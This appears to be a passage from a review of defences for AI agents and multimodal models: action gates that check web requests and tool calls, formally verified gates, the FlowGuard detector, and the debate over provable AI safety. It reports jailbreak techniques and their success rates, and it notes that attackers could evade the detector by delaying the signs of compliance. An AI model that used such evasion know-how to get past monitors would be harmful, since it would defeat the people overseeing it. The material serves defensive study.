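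Earlier work concluded that any defence against branch steering attacks would have to be probabilistic. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, avoids this by checking the web request that a click causes instead of the click. A request such as POST /loans/{id}/approve names the operation, so a program can compare it with what the current branch of the plan allows. None of the 199 attacks tested got through. On the cases that agents without these checks could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a planner.

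The 0% partly reflects the definition of a successful attack, which had to break the limits in force at that point. It shows that the checks work, but not that the limits, which a language model writes, match what the user wanted. If a site has no approved description of its operations, the system can restrict only which sites the agent contacts, so a harmful request to a permitted site would pass. The system also can't prevent effects that don't cross the network, such as deleting a local file.

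### Why this works for actions and not for text

A tool call has a name and a few arguments, and its effect doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it. Paying £40 to a saved payee does the same thing whatever conversation came before, so a program can check whether the call is on a list of permitted calls. Whether a paragraph is harmful depends on its meaning, the question and the reader, so a gate that checks text has the same limits as any other semantic filter.

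In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks whose harm lay in the reply itself still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel conversations, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. In the medical tests, some attacks made the agent ignore a patient's allergies, which requires no tool call.

Many tool calls also carry text. A gate can limit who receives an email, but not what the email means. A general tool such as a command line is harder to restrict, since its argument can be any program. Sankar and colleagues' gate blocks commands whose effect it can't determine.

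A gate can cover more cases if a language model answers small questions for it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes each call with a fixed set of labels, such as whether an argument came from untrusted content. A solver then searches all combinations of labels for one that the rules allow and a safety requirement forbids. If it finds none, the rules provably meet the requirement. But a language model assigns some of the labels, and the proof does not show that those labels are correct. If that model had to read a screenshot, the gate's decision would again depend on the image input. *NOMOS* (2026) is stricter. Its gate accepts only facts from real tool results and the user's own messages, and it decides in microseconds without calling a model.

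### Watching for disagreement between channels

Harmful text needs a different kind of check. One option is to monitor how the channels interact as the model runs. FlowGuard, the detector by Yeon and colleagues, runs the model three times for each request: with the text alone, with the image and a neutral prompt, and with both the text and the image. Each time, it records the probabilities of the first output token.

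It reduces these to four numbers. Two measure how far the combined prediction departs from each single-channel prediction, and one measures how much the single-channel predictions overlap. The fourth, S, is the average entropy (uncertainty) of the two single-channel predictions minus the entropy of the combined one. Suppose the answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 from the text alone, 0.8 from the image alone and 0.5 from both together. The entropies are 0.47, 0.72 and 1 bit, so S = 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. S is negative because combining the inputs made the model less certain, which is unusual for harmless requests.

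Yeon and colleagues trained an outlier detector on these numbers for 10,000 harmless image questions. It blocks requests that look unlike them, and it never saw an attack in training. Results on LLaVA-1.5-7B with one set of harmful requests:

| Attack | Channel | Success without FlowGuard | With FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Master Key | Both | 96.0% | 8.7% |
| Colour cipher | Both | 94.8% | 9.1% |
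| Pictures of text | Image | 84.0% | 7.2% |
| Many-shot prompt | Text | 58.4% | 14.2% |

The paper summarises its results as a fall in attack success rates from over 90% to below 15%, but the first figure is for the strongest attacks without the defence and the second is the defence's weakest result. Attacks that succeeded over 90% of the time without the defence succeeded about 9% of the time with it. The detector wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs and took about 1.3 seconds per request.

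These results are good, but they are not proof, because no theorem shows that a harmful request must produce unusual numbers. Yeon and colleagues tried attacks that aimed both to cause harm and to look normal, and none achieved both. They conclude that the two goals structurally conflict, but a few failed attacks can't establish that. Some attacks in their tests passed the check on the first token and looked abnormal only by the third, so an attacker could try to delay the signs of compliance.

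FlowGuard compares the user's question with a neutral question about the image. It doesn't compare a typed request with a drawing of that request, so it also doesn't test the consistency property.

### Guarantees for whole systems

The payment gate is a very small case of the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), where Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and the verifier proves that the specification holds within that model. For the gate, the world model is that money leaves the account only through the gate's calls, the specification is the £100 limit, and the proof takes two lines. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for systems that act on the physical world, and they accept limits on probabilities where certainty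 is impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only way to control AI more capable than people. An untrusted AI could search for the proof, because a proof is easy to check even though it may be very hard to find. They also propose using AI to convert what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can handle. For a model with several input types, this would replace the image encoder and the language model with code that is far easier to analyse. Nobody has done this for a model of useful size.

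Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols and not the world, so even a perfect verifier would prove only what follows from its world model. The most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, involve biology that nobody can model in enough detail, and the measurements a model starts from can be wrong. Faster verifiers wouldn't solve this problem, because it is separate from the size of networks.

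Supporters reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete. It can use wide ranges where knowledge is poor, and the system can stay within the situations the model covers. This reply works well for software. A bank's ledger determines what leaves an account, for example, so a model of the ledger can closely match what happens to the money. The reply works less well for a general assistant, since the world model would have to predict what people do with the assistant's answers.

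The gates built in 2026 give both sides some support. Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for corrected versions of 252 calls that the gate had refused because of a wrong argument. Lean found a corrected version of 88 of them, each with a checked proof, typically in two milliseconds. This is the division of labour that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, on a very small scale. But the gate's stated assumptions are that the rules are right and the reported state is true, and Dickson doubts both.

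Images make the second assumption harder to meet. Suppose a clinic's gate allows at most 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and an assistant reads a child's weight from a photographed chart. If it reads 18 kilograms as 81, the gate allows up to 1,215 milligrams, four and a half times the correct maximum of 270, even though the proof of the rule still holds.
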